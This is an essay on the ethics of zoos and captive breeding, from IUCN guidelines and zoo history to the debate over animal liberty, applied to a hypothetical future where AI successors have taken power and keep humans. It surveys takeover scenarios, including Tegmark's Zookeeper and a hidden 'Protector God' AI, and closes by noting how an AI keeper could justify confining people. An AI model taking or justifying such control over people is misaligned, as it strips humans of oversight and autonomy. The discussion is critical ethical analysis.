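# Zoo and captive-breeding ethics and the prospect of people kept by AI

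## Zoos, captive breeding and the idea of people kept by AI

The ethics of zoos and captive breeding concerns what people may do to wild animals in order to keep them, and what keepers owe the animals in their care. Much of the debate is about the complaint that a species can survive in captivity while its members lose their freedom and the way of life they evolved to lead. In *Captive for Life*, a study of breeding programmes for species that are extinct in the wild, the legal scholar Irus Braverman (2014) asks bluntly whether there are fates worse than death and whether captivity is one of them.

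Since at least 1970, some writers on artificial intelligence have applied the same idea to human beings. They imagine AI successors, meaning AI systems that have replaced people as the most powerful agents and hold final power over what happens to humans. In these scenarios, the successors let some people live as a kept population, which is a group of animals or humans that survives because a more powerful keeper provides for it and controls the terms. It is an open question whether such people could be free and flourish, or whether their keepers would only maintain and display them. Nobody has observed a case, whereas animal keeping has a long record and a settled vocabulary.

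### Kinds of keeping

National Geographic's encyclopedia entry *Zoo* defines a zoo as a place that holds animals in captivity and displays them to visitors. Captivity is confinement by a keeper who controls where the captives may go and much of how they live, and it does not require display. A sanctuary, for instance, takes in animals that cannot return to the wild, perhaps because of injury or years in a circus, and cares for them for their own sake, usually without breeding them. A breeding centre keeps animals chiefly as parents of the next generation, often out of public view. A reserve is a bounded territory set aside so that those within it can go on living there, mostly finding their own food and mates.

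Conservationists distinguish in situ conservation, which preserves a species where it lives by protecting its habitat, from ex situ conservation, which preserves it away from its natural conditions, as in zoos, breeding centres and gene banks. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) set out what ex situ conservation covers in its *Guidelines on the Use of Ex situ Management for Species Conservation* (2014).

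On this definition, ex situ individuals have less space than they or their offspring would naturally use, they live outside many of their natural ecological processes, and humans manage them to some degree. The managers typically control climate, food and water, shelter, the chance to reproduce, and exposure to predators and certain other natural causes of death. A tightly managed population in an artificial enclosure can be ex situ even within the species' natural range, and so can seeds in a freezer. Apart from the predators, the same list of controls would describe a comfortable human settlement run entirely by somebody else.

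IUCN treats the two terms as ends of a gradient. Rangers protect wild populations from poachers, control their predators, put out extra food, burn or flood land to improve the habitat, and restrict migration, so many nominally wild animals already live under partial management. There would likewise be many possible arrangements for people between a cage and full independence, and nobody could tell from the word "reserve" how much the inhabitants decided for themselves.

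IUCN acknowledges that not every captive population serves conservation, and it applies its guidelines only where conservation is the primary aim. It groups the possible roles of these populations into four types. Keepers can address the causes of a threat through research, training or public education. They can offset its effects, for example by raising young animals through the most dangerous stage of life and then releasing them. They can gain time by keeping an insurance population in case the wild one collapses. And they can supply animals to restore a wild population once the danger has passed. IUCN also recognizes cases in which a species has no foreseeable chance of lasting in the wild and the captive population is what remains of it.

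One ethically important condition IUCN sets is that the main benefit of a programme should be "at a higher level of organisation than the individual", meaning a population, a species or an ecosystem. IUCN addresses welfare later, among the resources and risks that planners must assess, and asks them to follow internationally accepted standards and to reduce stress or suffering. Planners must also consider whether to show the animals to the public or house them where visitors cannot disturb them, and what will happen to any animals left over once the programme has achieved its purpose. This priority is understandable in a body that exists to conserve species, but a programme could succeed completely by that measure whether its animals had lived well or badly.

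### From menagerie to conservation

Zoos came late to this purpose. The historian Dan Vandersommers traces their origin to the menageries that rulers from Mesopotamia to Mexico assembled as signs of wealth and conquest. His *What's All Happening at the Zoo?* dates the public zoo to 1793, when revolutionary France took the royal Jardin des Plantes into public ownership. London, Dublin, Antwerp, Melbourne and Philadelphia followed within decades. The new zoos offered science, recreation and relief from the city, but older habits persisted. In 1850 the London Zoo received the hippopotamus Obaysch, which the Ottoman viceroy of Egypt had given to the British consul general in exchange for some greyhounds and deer. Attendance doubled that year.

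In the decades around 1900, zoos began to present themselves as refuges for vanishing species. William Temple Hornaday, director of the New York Zoological Park, acquired 40 American bison in 1903, after hunters had nearly wiped out the wild herds. In 1907 his zoo sent 15 bison to the Wichita Mountains Wildlife Refuge, which Vandersommers calls the first successful reintroduction of the species. Zoos failed to save other species, or never really tried. The last thylacine, the last passenger pigeon and the last Carolina parakeet all died in zoos, and Vandersommers adds that zoos sometimes increased the threat to rare animals by collecting them.

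An EBSCO reference article on zoos places their general turn from entertainment to education and conservation in the middle of the twentieth century. The two dates are compatible, since a few directors such as Hornaday could run rescue projects long before most zoos changed their priorities. The profession's first joint conservation strategy came in 1993, according to *Building a Future for Wildlife*, a later strategy from the World Association of Zoos and Aquariums (WAZA). A further version, edited by Barongi, Fisken and colleagues (2015), was titled *Committing to Conservation*.

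Zoo practice may not have caught up with the titles. Over the twentieth century zoos came to breed more of their animals than they captured, but Vandersommers points out that the vast majority of those animals would never enter a natural habitat, and could not. In *From exploitation to conservation*, a history of zoos and their functions, Sampaio, Schiel and Souto (2020) acknowledge remarkable progress but still see a great need for improvement around the world. In the nineteenth century, keepers' reasons for holding lions improved but the lions got no more room to move, and Vandersommers remarks that a lion pacing its cage would not have known that it lived in a new kind of institution.

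### Pets, dogs and zoo animals

The best-known suggestion that AI might keep people is a remark about computers by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." It appeared in *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine article about a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute that could find a ramp and push a block off a platform. Minsky predicted that within three to eight years a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being, and that it would soon educate itself to a level beyond measure. Colleagues whom Darrach consulted thought fifteen years more realistic. Minsky also said that once computers had control, people might never get it back and might live only as long as the machines allowed.

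The timetable was badly wrong, but the remark does not depend on it. In the article, it follows an argument about reliance. Governments and firms hand the economy and national defence to machines because machines do the work better. Switching them off would then be, in Minsky's comparison, like cutting off the country's food supply, and a system that rates its own efficiency above its ethical obligations can do as it likes. People become a kept population gradually, through a series of conveniences rather than by conquest, and Darrach is explicit that the machines need bear no malice. Minsky also counted the pet's life as the lucky outcome, which suggests he had worse alternatives in mind but leaves open whether the life would be a good one.

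Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, compared people's future relationship with robots to that of dogs with humans. In an interview for the magazine *Omni*, published in edited form as Liversidge (1987), in *Profile of Claude Shannon*, Liversidge asked whether robots would ever be complex enough to be friends of people. Shannon thought they would. He saw no limit to what machines could do, and said he could picture a time when "we will be to robots as dogs are to humans". The headline of TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* presents this as a warning about superintelligent AI, while the article itself treats it as a picture of companionship and mutual respect. The context favours the article's reading, since the question was about friendship. Scientific American's *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory* offers some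 further evidence for it, reporting that he doubted machines would take over.

An owner usually values a pet as an individual and for its company, while a zoo values an animal largely as a specimen of its kind and can often replace it with another. Humans have also reshaped dogs over thousands of years to suit human life, so if robots kept people as we keep dogs, people might have changed a good deal to suit life with robots.

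The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) describes twelve futures that might follow the arrival of advanced AI. Conn (2017) summarises them in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* for the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded. In the "Zookeeper" scenario, an all-powerful AI lets some people live, and they feel like animals in a zoo and "lament their fate". Under the "Benevolent Dictator", an AI also runs society and enforces strict rules, but most people regard this as a good thing. Under the "Protector God", an almost omnipotent AI intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of control over their own destiny, and it hides so well that many doubt its existence.

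In all three scenarios, an AI holds the decisive power. In Conn's summary, much of the difference between them lies in how people feel about this, which is a weak basis for distinguishing them. If the grandchildren of the people in the zoo did not lament their situation, because they had never known anything else, they would no longer quite fit the summary's description of the Zookeeper scenario, even though their circumstances were the same.

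In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026), Jean-Paul Van Belle, an information systems researcher at the University of Cape Town, considers how an artificial superintelligence with experiences of its own might judge humanity. An appendix grades some of Tegmark's futures from the human point of view. A peaceful utopia and the Protector God rate "very good", and the Benevolent Dictator rates "good". The Zookeeper, who keeps some people alive and gives them some care, rates "very bad", and only the death of everyone rates lower.

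Van Belle doesn't explain why he grades the zoo outcome as very bad. It may be because only some people survive, because the care is partial, or because living in a zoo is bad in itself. Just after the table, though, he suggests that a superintelligence might find it trivial, even fun, to set up parts of the Earth or space stations as a "zoo" or Garden of Eden in which people would live happily and fulfilled. He hopes it would admit everybody, "or at least all 'good' humans", which would leave the superintelligence to decide who qualifies. To judge whether a zoo would be nearly the worst future or a kind of paradise, we need to know how much captivity harms those who are well cared for, and there is evidence on this from animals.

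### The argument from captivity

Set out in steps, the comparison between zoo animals and kept people runs as follows.

1. Captivity costs animals something that survival does not repay.
2. Certain features of captivity explain that cost.
3. People kept by AI successors could face the same features.
4. So human survival would not, on its own, show that things had gone well.

This conclusion means only that we should not count a future as a success just because people are alive in it. Someone could accept it and still think that a kept human life would be worth living, or much better than extinction.

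A defender of zoos can resist the first step in two ways. She can deny that captivity harms the animals, at least in a good zoo, where they eat well, are safe from predators and show no sign of distress. Or she can accept that it harms them but argue that survival makes up for the harm, because without captive breeding there would be no animals of that kind. IUCN's distinction between levels raises a problem for the second reply. Survival benefits the species, while the harm falls on individual animals, and it is not obvious how a benefit to the species compensates them. The reply is much stronger when a keeper takes in a particular animal that would otherwise have died, since the animal that is harmed also benefits.

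Critics of zoos disagree about the second step. The philosopher Dale Jamieson bases his case mainly on the loss of liberty. Other proposed harms include poor health and frustrated behaviour, the keeper's control over mating and death, the changes captivity causes in later generations, and life in front of spectators. Some political philosophers would add the keeper's unchecked power, to which a pampered pet is as subject as a caged lion. The disagreement matters because if small cages and bad food did all the harm, generous enclosures would remove it, and AI successors could presumably provide them. Harm from the confinement itself, or from the keeper's power, would remain however good the conditions were.

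The third step requires only that the same cause be at work in people and animals, which has to be checked feature by feature. Some features will not carry over. A wolf's need to travel long distances, for example, has no exact human counterpart. Others may weigh more heavily on people, who would know that someone was keeping them, could read about a time when nobody did, and might want a say in what came next. People could also have one advantage over animals, because a keeper could ask them what they wanted. IUCN wants conservation planners to consult field workers, zoo staff, governments and local communities, but no one can consult the animals. It is hard to say how much being asked would help people if the keeper remained free to ignore the answer. The experience of prisoners and others confined by people offers a partial check on which features matter to human beings, though no human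 jailer has had nearly as great an advantage in power as the keeper in this argument would have.

### Prediction and moral test

One use of the comparison is to predict that AI successors would preserve people much as people preserve species. Van Belle leans toward this prediction in places. He reasons that if even selfish humanity can set aside vast tracts of land for conservation, a superintelligence is unlikely to see people as a threat to the resources it needs. He also proposes an "insurance" principle, under which higher beings would protect older species because they understood that certain qualities, once lost, might be impossible to recover. He gives this principle high confidence, but he describes such ratings as subjective and says that no empirical evidence supports his list of principles. The point about land shows at most that preserving people would take few resources, not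 that the AI would want to preserve them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with current methods would probably kill everyone. They reject the prediction in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, published on the If Anyone Builds It website as a supplement to their book, mainly because they expect an AI to end up with strange and complicated desires, among which a humanlike wish to preserve nature would be an unlikely coincidence. Even if an AI did have that wish, they find little comfort in it, because people preserve nature selectively. People rally to the panda but let the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog die out, and many would gladly be rid of the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Given the technology, they might also alter what they saved, for instance by changing the screwworm fly so that its larvae no longer tunnel through living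 flesh. An AI's urge to preserve would presumably be just as mixed up with its other values. It might find some human states of mind as repugnant as we find the screwworm's habits, and breed people without loneliness, or without music. On this view, an AI would let people lead flourishing lives only if it cared about that in particular, and somebody would have to work out how to make it care.

The first reason rests on a large and contested claim about how AI systems acquire their goals. The second assumes much less, and zoo history supports it. Hornaday's bison got their refuge only after hunters had nearly wiped them out, and several other species got only a cage for the last survivor. Taken at face value, this precedent suggests that a keeper would save only a remnant, late, and choose it to suit the keeper's taste. Besides counting against a forecast, the second reason leads to the same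 conclusion as the argument from captivity, because the altered people in Yudkowsky and Soares's example have survived and something has still gone wrong for them.

The other use of the comparison is as a moral test, to work out what AI successors would owe people if they kept them. The answer does not depend on how likely that is. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that no AI would bother to keep us can still say what would be wrong with being kept badly, or with being kept at all. The test is also useful now to anyone deciding which futures with AI are worth aiming at, because Tegmark's Zookeeper scenario would meet a standard that required only humanity's survival.

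Such tests more often run the other way, from people to animals. In 2008 a visitor to the website AskPhilosophers asked whether zoos are ethical, given that beings superior to us might one day treat us as we treat lesser species. The philosopher Allen Stairs replied that superiority may not be the issue. On a view that Stairs (2008) takes from Kant, any being that can recognise right and wrong and act accordingly is a person, and even a much cleverer being may not use a person merely as a means. Sloths are probably not persons in this sense, so keeping them in a zoo might be acceptable. Stairs declined to say whether it is, but said the answer depends at least partly on whether they can thrive there.

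If Stairs is right, the case for keeping people does not depend on the case for keeping zoo animals. Someone who sees nothing wrong with a good zoo could still object to one for humans, and would learn from the animals only how captivity affects those who live in it. Under the Kantian principle, it is wrong to breed people for amusement or put them on show. It is less clear that it is wrong to confine them for their own protection, feed and house them well, and want nothing from them in return.

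## Whether captivity wrongs an animal by taking its liberty

In *Against Zoos* (1985), Jamieson argues for a moral presumption against keeping wild animals in captivity, because it deprives them of liberty. An animal has liberty when nobody stops it from moving and acting as it chooses. This objection would apply even to a zoo whose animals were all healthy and well fed.

1. Captivity severely restricts an animal's liberty, and so takes away goods that depend on liberty, such as gathering its own food, developing a social order with its fellows and behaving in ways natural to it.
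2. Most animals have a very important interest in staying in the wild and out of confinement.
3. We should respect an animal's most important interests unless a more stringent duty conflicts with them.
4. So there is a presumption against keeping wild animals captive, and a zoo can defeat it only by producing important benefits that nobody could get in another way.

Jamieson says this follows from most reasonable moral theories, including those on which we owe animals nothing directly. Kant held that we can judge a man's heart by how he treats animals, and he condemned the man who shoots a faithful dog once it is too old to work. By the same reasoning, someone who denies wild animals their liberty for no good reason deserves harsh judgement. This reasoning is weaker against a zoo director who sincerely believes she is saving a species, since her motives may be good even if she is wrong about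 the animals. The argument therefore rests mainly on Jamieson's claim that confinement damages an important interest of the animals themselves, for which he gives little support.

According to university lecture notes titled *Dale Jamieson, "Zoos Revisited"*, Jamieson argued in that later essay (1995) that without a presumption against captivity, it would not matter morally whether we kept an animal captive, and we might as well flip a coin. *Freedom and Animal Welfare* (Browning and Veit, 2021) quotes a more careful thought experiment of his. Suppose a zoo could guarantee an animal a life at least as good as it would have in the wild, and that keeping it there brought no further benefit to anyone. Jamieson believes most people would still think it morally preferable for the animal to be free. The example removes every difference except the confinement, so it is a fair test of whether liberty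 counts separately from welfare. But it relies on what most people would think, and it gives no further reason to someone who considers the two situations morally equal.

The lecture notes also record Jamieson's answers to some common defences of zoos. One defence is that animals born in captivity lose nothing, since they have never known freedom. Jamieson thinks never having known freedom makes their situation more tragic. Another is that many of these animals would die in the wild. He replies that concern for their welfare may then outweigh the presumption against captivity but does not abolish it, and he thinks we owe compensation to the animals we place in captivity. The notes raise the difficulty that if welfare can outweigh the presumption for an animal born in a zoo, it might also do so for a wild one that would live longer and more contentedly in captivity.

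### Amusement, education and research

Jamieson asks whether each benefit that zoos commonly claim is important enough and whether it requires captive animals. Most visitors come to enjoy themselves, and a zoo that ignored this would soon be short of money, but Jamieson cannot see how their enjoyment could be important enough to justify confining animals. Many curators agree, and some defend attractions such as baby elephant walks only as a way to hold people's attention long enough to teach them something.

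Jamieson doubts that visitors learn much. In a 1979 paper, Stephen Kellert reported that zoo-goers knew far less about animals than backpackers, hunters or fishermen did, and only slightly more than people who claimed no interest in animals. They also had the usual prejudices, with 73 per cent disliking rattlesnakes and only 4 per cent disliking elephants. Edward Ludwig, who studied the zoo in Buffalo, New York, found in 1981 that people moved quickly past most cages and stopped mainly for baby animals or for those begging, feeding or making sounds. These findings are weak evidence about what zoos teach, because the visitors might have known even less before they came, and both studies are more than forty years old. Jamieson also suggests, independently of these studies, that films, slides and lectures could provide most of the same education, and that an empty cage with a notice explaining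 why it was empty might do better.

Jamieson discusses research at more length. He says that few zoos do any and that zoo scientists often study animals in the wild, which a government agency could fund just as well. Captivity does make it easier to study animals' anatomy and diseases. One aim of that work is to make zoo animals healthier and happier, which is worthwhile if there are going to be zoos but cannot be a reason for having them. Another is to find animal models of human illness. Jamieson cites an article that recommends zoo animals for studying lead poisoning, since they often get it from chewing paint and breathing city air, and he points out that many people get it the same way. A third aim is knowledge for its own sake, which he values but thinks we can pursue by means that "do not exact such a high moral price". Even if the case for research succeeded, it would justify only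 a few very good zoos, not the hundreds that exist. The last benefit he considers is preserving species, and he asks whether it is really better to confine a few gorillas than to let the species die out.

The requirement that captivity be the only way to obtain a benefit is strict. A defender of zoos could fairly object that Jamieson treats a rough substitute as an equivalent, since watching a film of an elephant is not quite the same as standing near one. How good the substitute has to be depends on how strong the presumption against captivity is, and "Zoos Revisited" apparently leaves that unclear. It also matters why animals need liberty. If they need it only as a means to other things, a zoo could hope to satisfy Jamieson by supplying those things.

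### Cochrane's objection

The political theorist Alasdair Cochrane thinks that for most animals liberty is good only as a means to other goods. *Do animals have an interest in liberty?* (Cochrane 2009) starts from the idea that someone has an interest in a thing when it makes life go better for her. The interest is instrumental if the thing helps only by leading to some other good, such as pleasure or relief from suffering, and intrinsic if the thing is good for her in itself.

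Cochrane uses two cases to show that people have an intrinsic interest in liberty. Truman Burbank, in the film *The Truman Show*, has a pleasant life, good friends and a loving wife, but does not know that his life is a television programme and that his wife and friends are actors. If liberty mattered only as a source of pleasure, Truman would lack nothing important. A woman raised as a slave, in the second case, has learned to think her life worth less than her master's and wants above all to serve him. She gets what she wants, so the value of liberty cannot lie only in satisfying desires either. One could answer that Truman's pleasure doesn't count because he does not govern himself, or that the slave's desires don't count because she never freely chose them. Cochrane replies that both answers rely on liberty being good in itself.

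On Cochrane's account, Truman and the slave lack the chance to exercise their autonomy, the capacity to "frame, revise and pursue" a conception of the good. An autonomous being can not only act on her desires but also ask whether they fit with what she values, and change course. Cochrane finds little in the bodies or behaviour of fish, frogs, rats or cats to suggest that they can do this. He is unsure about great apes, whales and dolphins, so as a precaution he would have states outlaw keeping them.

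Cochrane compares a horse bred, raised and trained for show-jumping with a human being bred, raised and trained in the same way to be a gymnast. Even kind trainers would obviously harm the gymnast, because they would be imposing a way of life on someone who could have chosen her own. The horse could not have chosen one, so violent training or a bad stable would harm it by making it suffer, and its loss of liberty would add no further harm. Cochrane also answers Jamieson's point about natural behaviour. A stag that fights for territory and mates may be a better example of a stag, but the loser is often painfully injured, and the fight has hardly made its life better.

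Cochrane does not defend zoos in general. He argues that an instrumental interest can be as pressing as an intrinsic one, and that an animal in a cramped or barren enclosure has a strong interest in getting out. He says polar bears and elephants need so much space that close confinement will always harm them. But where reform can end the suffering, he would regulate the zoo rather than abolish it. In Jamieson's case of two equally well-off animals, one free and one captive, he would presumably see no reason to prefer freedom for the animal's own sake, unless the animal was an ape or a dolphin.

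### Control over daily life

In *The Ethics of Captivity* (2011), an essay for the National Humanities Center, the philosopher Lori Gruen grants that perhaps only humans have a conception of the good life, but she denies that autonomy requires one. Many animals decide what to do, when to do it and with whom. They save tools for later, cache food, deceive each other, and make and break alliances, and members of the same group differ in what they eat and whose company they keep. Gruen argues that an animal that directs its own life in this way is autonomous enough for its liberty to be valuable in itself, and that a keeper who takes over that control does something ethically problematic even if the animal does not suffer.

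In *Free as a Bird?*, published on Justice Everywhere, Angie Pepper reaches a similar view by looking at why people value freedom. We want to choose our own friends, food and risks, and we would think less of our successes if somebody else had handed them to us. Neither attitude has much to do with having a philosophy of life, and Pepper believes that animals share the underlying interest in controlling their daily existence. She quotes Tom Regan's comparison between a captive wolf fed by a keeper and a wolf that uses effort and ingenuity to get food with its pack. The second wolf also gets satisfaction from obtaining the food. This is plausible, but satisfaction is a feeling, so Cochrane could count it as part of the wolf's welfare and say the zoo should provide something comparable.

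One commentator on Gruen's essay argues that her definition of autonomy may exclude animals. It rules out desires that an individual has but cannot control, such as an addiction. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that animals could work out how to get what they wanted but could not ask whether they ought to want it. If he was right, all their desires might be outside their control in Gruen's sense. A chimpanzee that plans ahead and forms alliances could still fail her test, because passing it would require the capacity for reflection that she hoped to do without. The commentator also doubts that every small liberty matters. Blinking on purpose instead of automatically makes nobody's life better, but choosing a lifelong partner might, even for an animal.

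Schmidt (2015), in *Why Animals have an Interest in Freedom*, argues that keepers should aim to give animals liberty even if it is only instrumentally valuable to them. Cochrane's conclusion also assumes that keepers can provide the benefits of liberty without providing liberty itself. Schmidt thinks they often cannot, because they don't know what those benefits are. An animal's needs change as it ages and may differ from those of others of its species, and keepers cannot ask it what it needs. They will therefore usually do best to leave it more options.

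Schmidt adds that having control is itself good for animals. In an experiment by Martin Seligman and Steve Maier, two groups of dogs received the same electric shocks, but only one group could stop them, by pressing a panel. Those dogs recovered quickly, while the others later showed signs of learned helplessness. Schmidt's argument restores something close to Jamieson's presumption without claiming that animals value freedom for its own sake. But it rests largely on the keeper's ignorance, so it would weaken as the keeper learned more about the animals.

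### The captive who does not know

Another commentator, Robert Jones, asked whether a captor could meet all of an animal's psychological needs while frustrating its liberty. If the animal needs to direct its own life, a keeper who prevents this leaves a psychological need unmet, so no captive lacks only liberty. Gruen answered with the example of Truman, who lives happily in captivity without knowing he is a captive. Gruen thinks that even if a captor meets all of someone's needs, and perhaps makes her life easier and in some sense richer, she would have a better life, all things considered, if she played a major role in meeting those needs herself.

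Gruen and Cochrane agree that Truman's life lacks something but disagree about what. Gruen thinks he lacks an active part in running his own life, which an animal could lack too. Cochrane thinks he lacks the chance to make and follow life plans, which most animals could never have done anyway. Truman's case cannot settle the disagreement, partly because his captors also lie to him, and some of our unease may be about the lies. Cochrane's contented slave knows that she is a slave, but her upbringing has taught her to think little of herself, which is a separate wrong. In a cleaner case, the captive would know that someone was keeping her, believe nothing false about her own worth, and like her life. Cochrane's theory implies that she would still lack something important if she had no say in how she lived. Probably fewer people would feel sure of that than feel sure that Truman lacks something.

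Browning and Veit discuss a case closer to a zoo, from Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Slaughterhouse-Five*, in which aliens kidnap a human couple and put them on display. To keep them busy, the aliens tell them to manage a large stock-market investment, which they can collect when they return to Earth. The couple enjoy the work and celebrate their successes. The usual reaction is that their lives are still going badly, because what they do has no real connection to the results they celebrate. Browning and Veit are not certain that such stories show that human welfare requires autonomy, and they doubt that the reasons would apply to animals. A zoo monkey that solves a puzzle feeder, for example, gets real food.

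### How free wild animals are

Browning and Veit understand welfare as how life feels to the animal, so they think liberty can improve welfare only by improving those feelings. Having liberty may itself do this. Monkeys given a switch for the lights in their enclosure turn low lights up and bright lights down, which suggests that they value the control more than either level of light. Animals also often work for food that they could get without working. But zoos can provide such control with switches and puzzle feeders. Many now let animals choose between different temperatures, light levels and ground surfaces, make training sessions voluntary, and experiment with devices such as showers that elephants and tortoises can turn on themselves.

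Browning and Veit also reject the idea that animals in the wild are free, quoting Heini Hediger, a founder of zoo biology, who wrote that "the free animal does not live in freedom". Neighbours confine most wild animals to a territory, where they follow the same tracks between food, water and shelter, often at the same times each day. Predators limit when and where they can go, and dominant rivals prevent many males from ever mating. Jenny Gray, who has run Zoos Victoria in Australia and wrote *Zoo Ethics*, gives the example of elephants that want to wallow in mud during the dry months, when there isn't any. A keeper could provide some. In the passage Browning and Veit quote, Gray thinks captivity could conceivably expand an animal's choices by removing many of the limits it would face in the wild.

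This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a zoo animal has exchanged complete freedom for none. Whether real zoos expand their animals' choices is a factual question, and Browning and Veit say that there is almost no work on how to compare welfare in captivity with welfare in the wild. But living longer or more happily is not the same as being free. According to the lecture notes, Jamieson responds that calling zoo animals freer is like calling prisoners freer than other people because they get three meals a day.

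*Incarcerating Animals and Egregious Losses of Freedoms* (2022), a chapter in a book on human and animal imprisonment, similarly criticizes the Five Freedoms, a British welfare standard that has spread from farms to zoos and laboratories. Four of the five are freedoms from hunger and thirst, discomfort, pain and disease, and fear and distress. An animal could have all four in a locked enclosure. The chapter concludes that no captivity is good, but its objection to the word "freedom" cannot establish that, because food and safety are real benefits even if the word is wrong for them.

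It may also matter who or what imposes the limits. In a comment on Gruen's essay, Stephen Blatti observed that the Earth confines us all but is not our captor, because it does not mean to confine us. Browning and Veit agree that deliberate human action distinguishes the limits of a zoo from those of the wild, but they see no reason to think this makes the zoo's limits worse from the animal's point of view. They may well be right about a lizard, but people mind the difference a great deal. Someone locked in at home has no less room to move than someone snowed in, but can blame whoever locked the door.

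### People, infants and monks

Cochrane doubts that captivity in itself harms a horse, because a horse cannot form, revise and follow aims of its own. People can, so the same reasoning implies that captivity in itself does harm them. Like Stairs's Kantian principle, this reasoning allows someone to accept good zoos and still object to AI successors that kept people healthy, amused and confined. Stairs's principle left some room for a keeper who wanted nothing from people. Cochrane's account leaves less, because it implies that running people's lives harms them whether or not the keeper gains.

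Schmidt's argument protects people less than it protects animals, because a very capable AI might know what people need much better than a zookeeper knows what an elephant needs, and could ask them. Schmidt also points out that confinement can be especially stressful for animals because they don't understand its purpose, whereas a person can understand why she needs an unpleasant medical procedure. So a frightened animal may suffer more in captivity than a person does, although people lose something that most animals never had. Someone who believes that human welfare depends only on how life feels could deny that a happy kept person loses anything, but she would have to say the same about Truman.

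Jamieson's tests apply fairly easily to people kept by AI. An AI that kept people because it liked watching them would fail the test of importance, and one that kept them out of curiosity would not need to, because it could study people who were free to leave. Protection is a more serious reason, but Cochrane holds that there is always a presumption against paternalism towards autonomous people whose freedom does not impinge on others. He does not think that people need radically free lives, so an AI that prevented a few dangerous activities might do little harm. It would do much more harm if it chose people's work and partners for them, as the trainers chose the gymnast's life.

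If autonomy gives people their intrinsic interest in liberty, then babies and adults with severe mental disabilities have no such interest. Cochrane accepts this, but replies that they still have important interests in avoiding suffering and staying alive. He adds that it would be absurd to say we violate a baby's intrinsic interests by putting her in a nappy, and that we are often obliged to interfere with small children, for instance by feeding and educating them. Gruen avoids the problem of infants by defining a captive as a normally functioning adult, which excludes dependent children.

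Cochrane thinks interfering with toddlers is justified because they cannot yet form and revise their own aims, not because their parents are cleverer. An adult who can do this keeps that capacity however far her keeper surpasses her, so this reasoning would not justify an AI successor in treating her like a toddler. The children of a kept population are a harder case. Cochrane rules out using a child in ways that would harm her later, and ordinarily any use of her against her parents' wishes. An upbringing that fitted her only for a life somebody else had planned would seem to harm her later, as the gymnast's upbringing does. Her parents' wishes would be little protection if they were captives themselves.

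A monk who chooses to enter an enclosed order gives up travel, property and much of his say over how he spends the day, yet few people would think that the monastery wrongs him. Schmidt mentions entering a monastery as a restriction that may not be a problem for freedom, because the person takes it on voluntarily. Cochrane can agree, since he thinks individuals should decide whether to hand over authority for parts of their lives. The monk used his autonomy when he entered, and he goes on using it if he can reconsider and leave.

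People could in principle agree to live under an AI keeper, as a monk agrees to live in a monastery, and a keeper that accepted refusals would answer much of the objection from liberty. But someone whose only alternative was death would not be choosing as the monk does. The agreement would also cover only those who made it. A monastery replaces its members by admitting adults who ask to join, whereas a kept population would replace its members by having children, born into an arrangement their parents had accepted for them.

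## Health, behaviour and natural ways of living in captivity

If liberty matters to most animals only as a means to other goods, as Cochrane holds, the case against a zoo depends on whether its animals lack those goods. Zoos record births and deaths, and researchers have spent many hours watching captive animals, so there is a good deal of evidence on this. The conclusions it supports depend partly on what it means for an animal to fare well.

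### Three accounts of animal welfare

In 1997 the animal welfare scientist David Fraser and his colleagues distinguished three concerns people have about animals. *Alternative Practices in Organic Dairy Production and Effects on Animal Behavior*, a review of organic farming, describes all three. The first is biological functioning, meaning that an animal should be healthy and its body should work properly. The second is feelings, particularly freedom from negative emotional states. The third is natural living, the view that an animal fares well when it can live as its species evolved to live. People tend to stress one concern over the others. Organic farmers, for example, tend to care most about natural living.

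The concerns overlap, since illness usually feels bad, but they can conflict, as they do for polar bears. *Survival improvements of marine mammals in zoological institutions mirror historical advances*, which covers four species, reports that polar bears survived better in zoos than in the wild in every period, even before 1990. But *The welfare problems of wide-ranging Carnivora reflect naturally itinerant lifestyles* (Bandeli, Mellor and colleagues, 2023) reports that zoo polar bears that pace do so for a median of 52 per cent of the time they are observed. Zoo polar bears do well if judged only by how long they live, but the pacing suggests that many of them feel bad. Someone who values natural living would also object that the bears never hunt seals, however they felt.

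The three accounts once seemed to compete. According to *Updating Animal Welfare Thinking*, scientists now widely treat functioning and feelings as parts of one system, because an animal's bodily state and experience affect each other. Natural living is harder to fit in. Browning and Veit think it relies on the idea that each species has an essence, which they consider biologically untenable, and they see no convincing reason to think that natural behaviour is good in itself. *Translating Ethical Principles into Law, Regulations and Workable Animal Welfare Practices* gives natural living a more modest role, as a benchmark for judging how human restrictions affect animals. When a keeper prevents an animal from roaming, digging or living in a large group as it otherwise would, the benchmark shows us what to check. We then need evidence about the animal's health and feelings to judge whether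 it is worse off.

### How long zoo animals live

Tidière, Gaillard and colleagues (2016), in *Comparative analyses of longevity and senescence reveal variable survival benefits*, compared zoo and wild populations of 59 mammal species. They defined longevity as the age by which 90 per cent of the animals alive at one year old had died. By this measure, 84 per cent of the species, including all the carnivores, lived longer in zoos than in the wild.

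The benefit was greatest for fast-living species, which breed early and often and usually die young in the wild. Zoos protect these animals from predators, disease and fights with their own kind. Slow-living species, which breed late and live long, already have low death rates in the wild, so they benefit less from zoos. Some aged faster or lived slightly shorter lives in zoos.

The authors counted from the first birthday, so their figures leave out the deaths of newborn animals, which are common in some zoo species. They also used only generations old enough for nearly all the animals to have died, so the results for long-lived species mostly reflect how zoos kept them decades ago. The wild data vary in quality, and for nine species the original studies did not report sample sizes, so the authors assumed 100 animals of each sex. They found no sign that data quality changed the overall pattern.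 That pattern is probably sound for mammals in general but a poor guide to any one species in a modern zoo.

Defenders of zoos can draw heavily on these findings. *Captivity, Liberation, Conservation, the Wild*, a short essay from the University of Zurich's clinic for zoo animals, notes that nature harms animals every day and concludes that anyone who cares only about individual welfare should prefer a well-designed artificial environment to the wild. The essay accepts that some zoos are bad habitats but argues that a good one is valuable in itself. AI successors could defend a human enclosure in the same way, by pointing to the accidents, illnesses and murders they had prevented.

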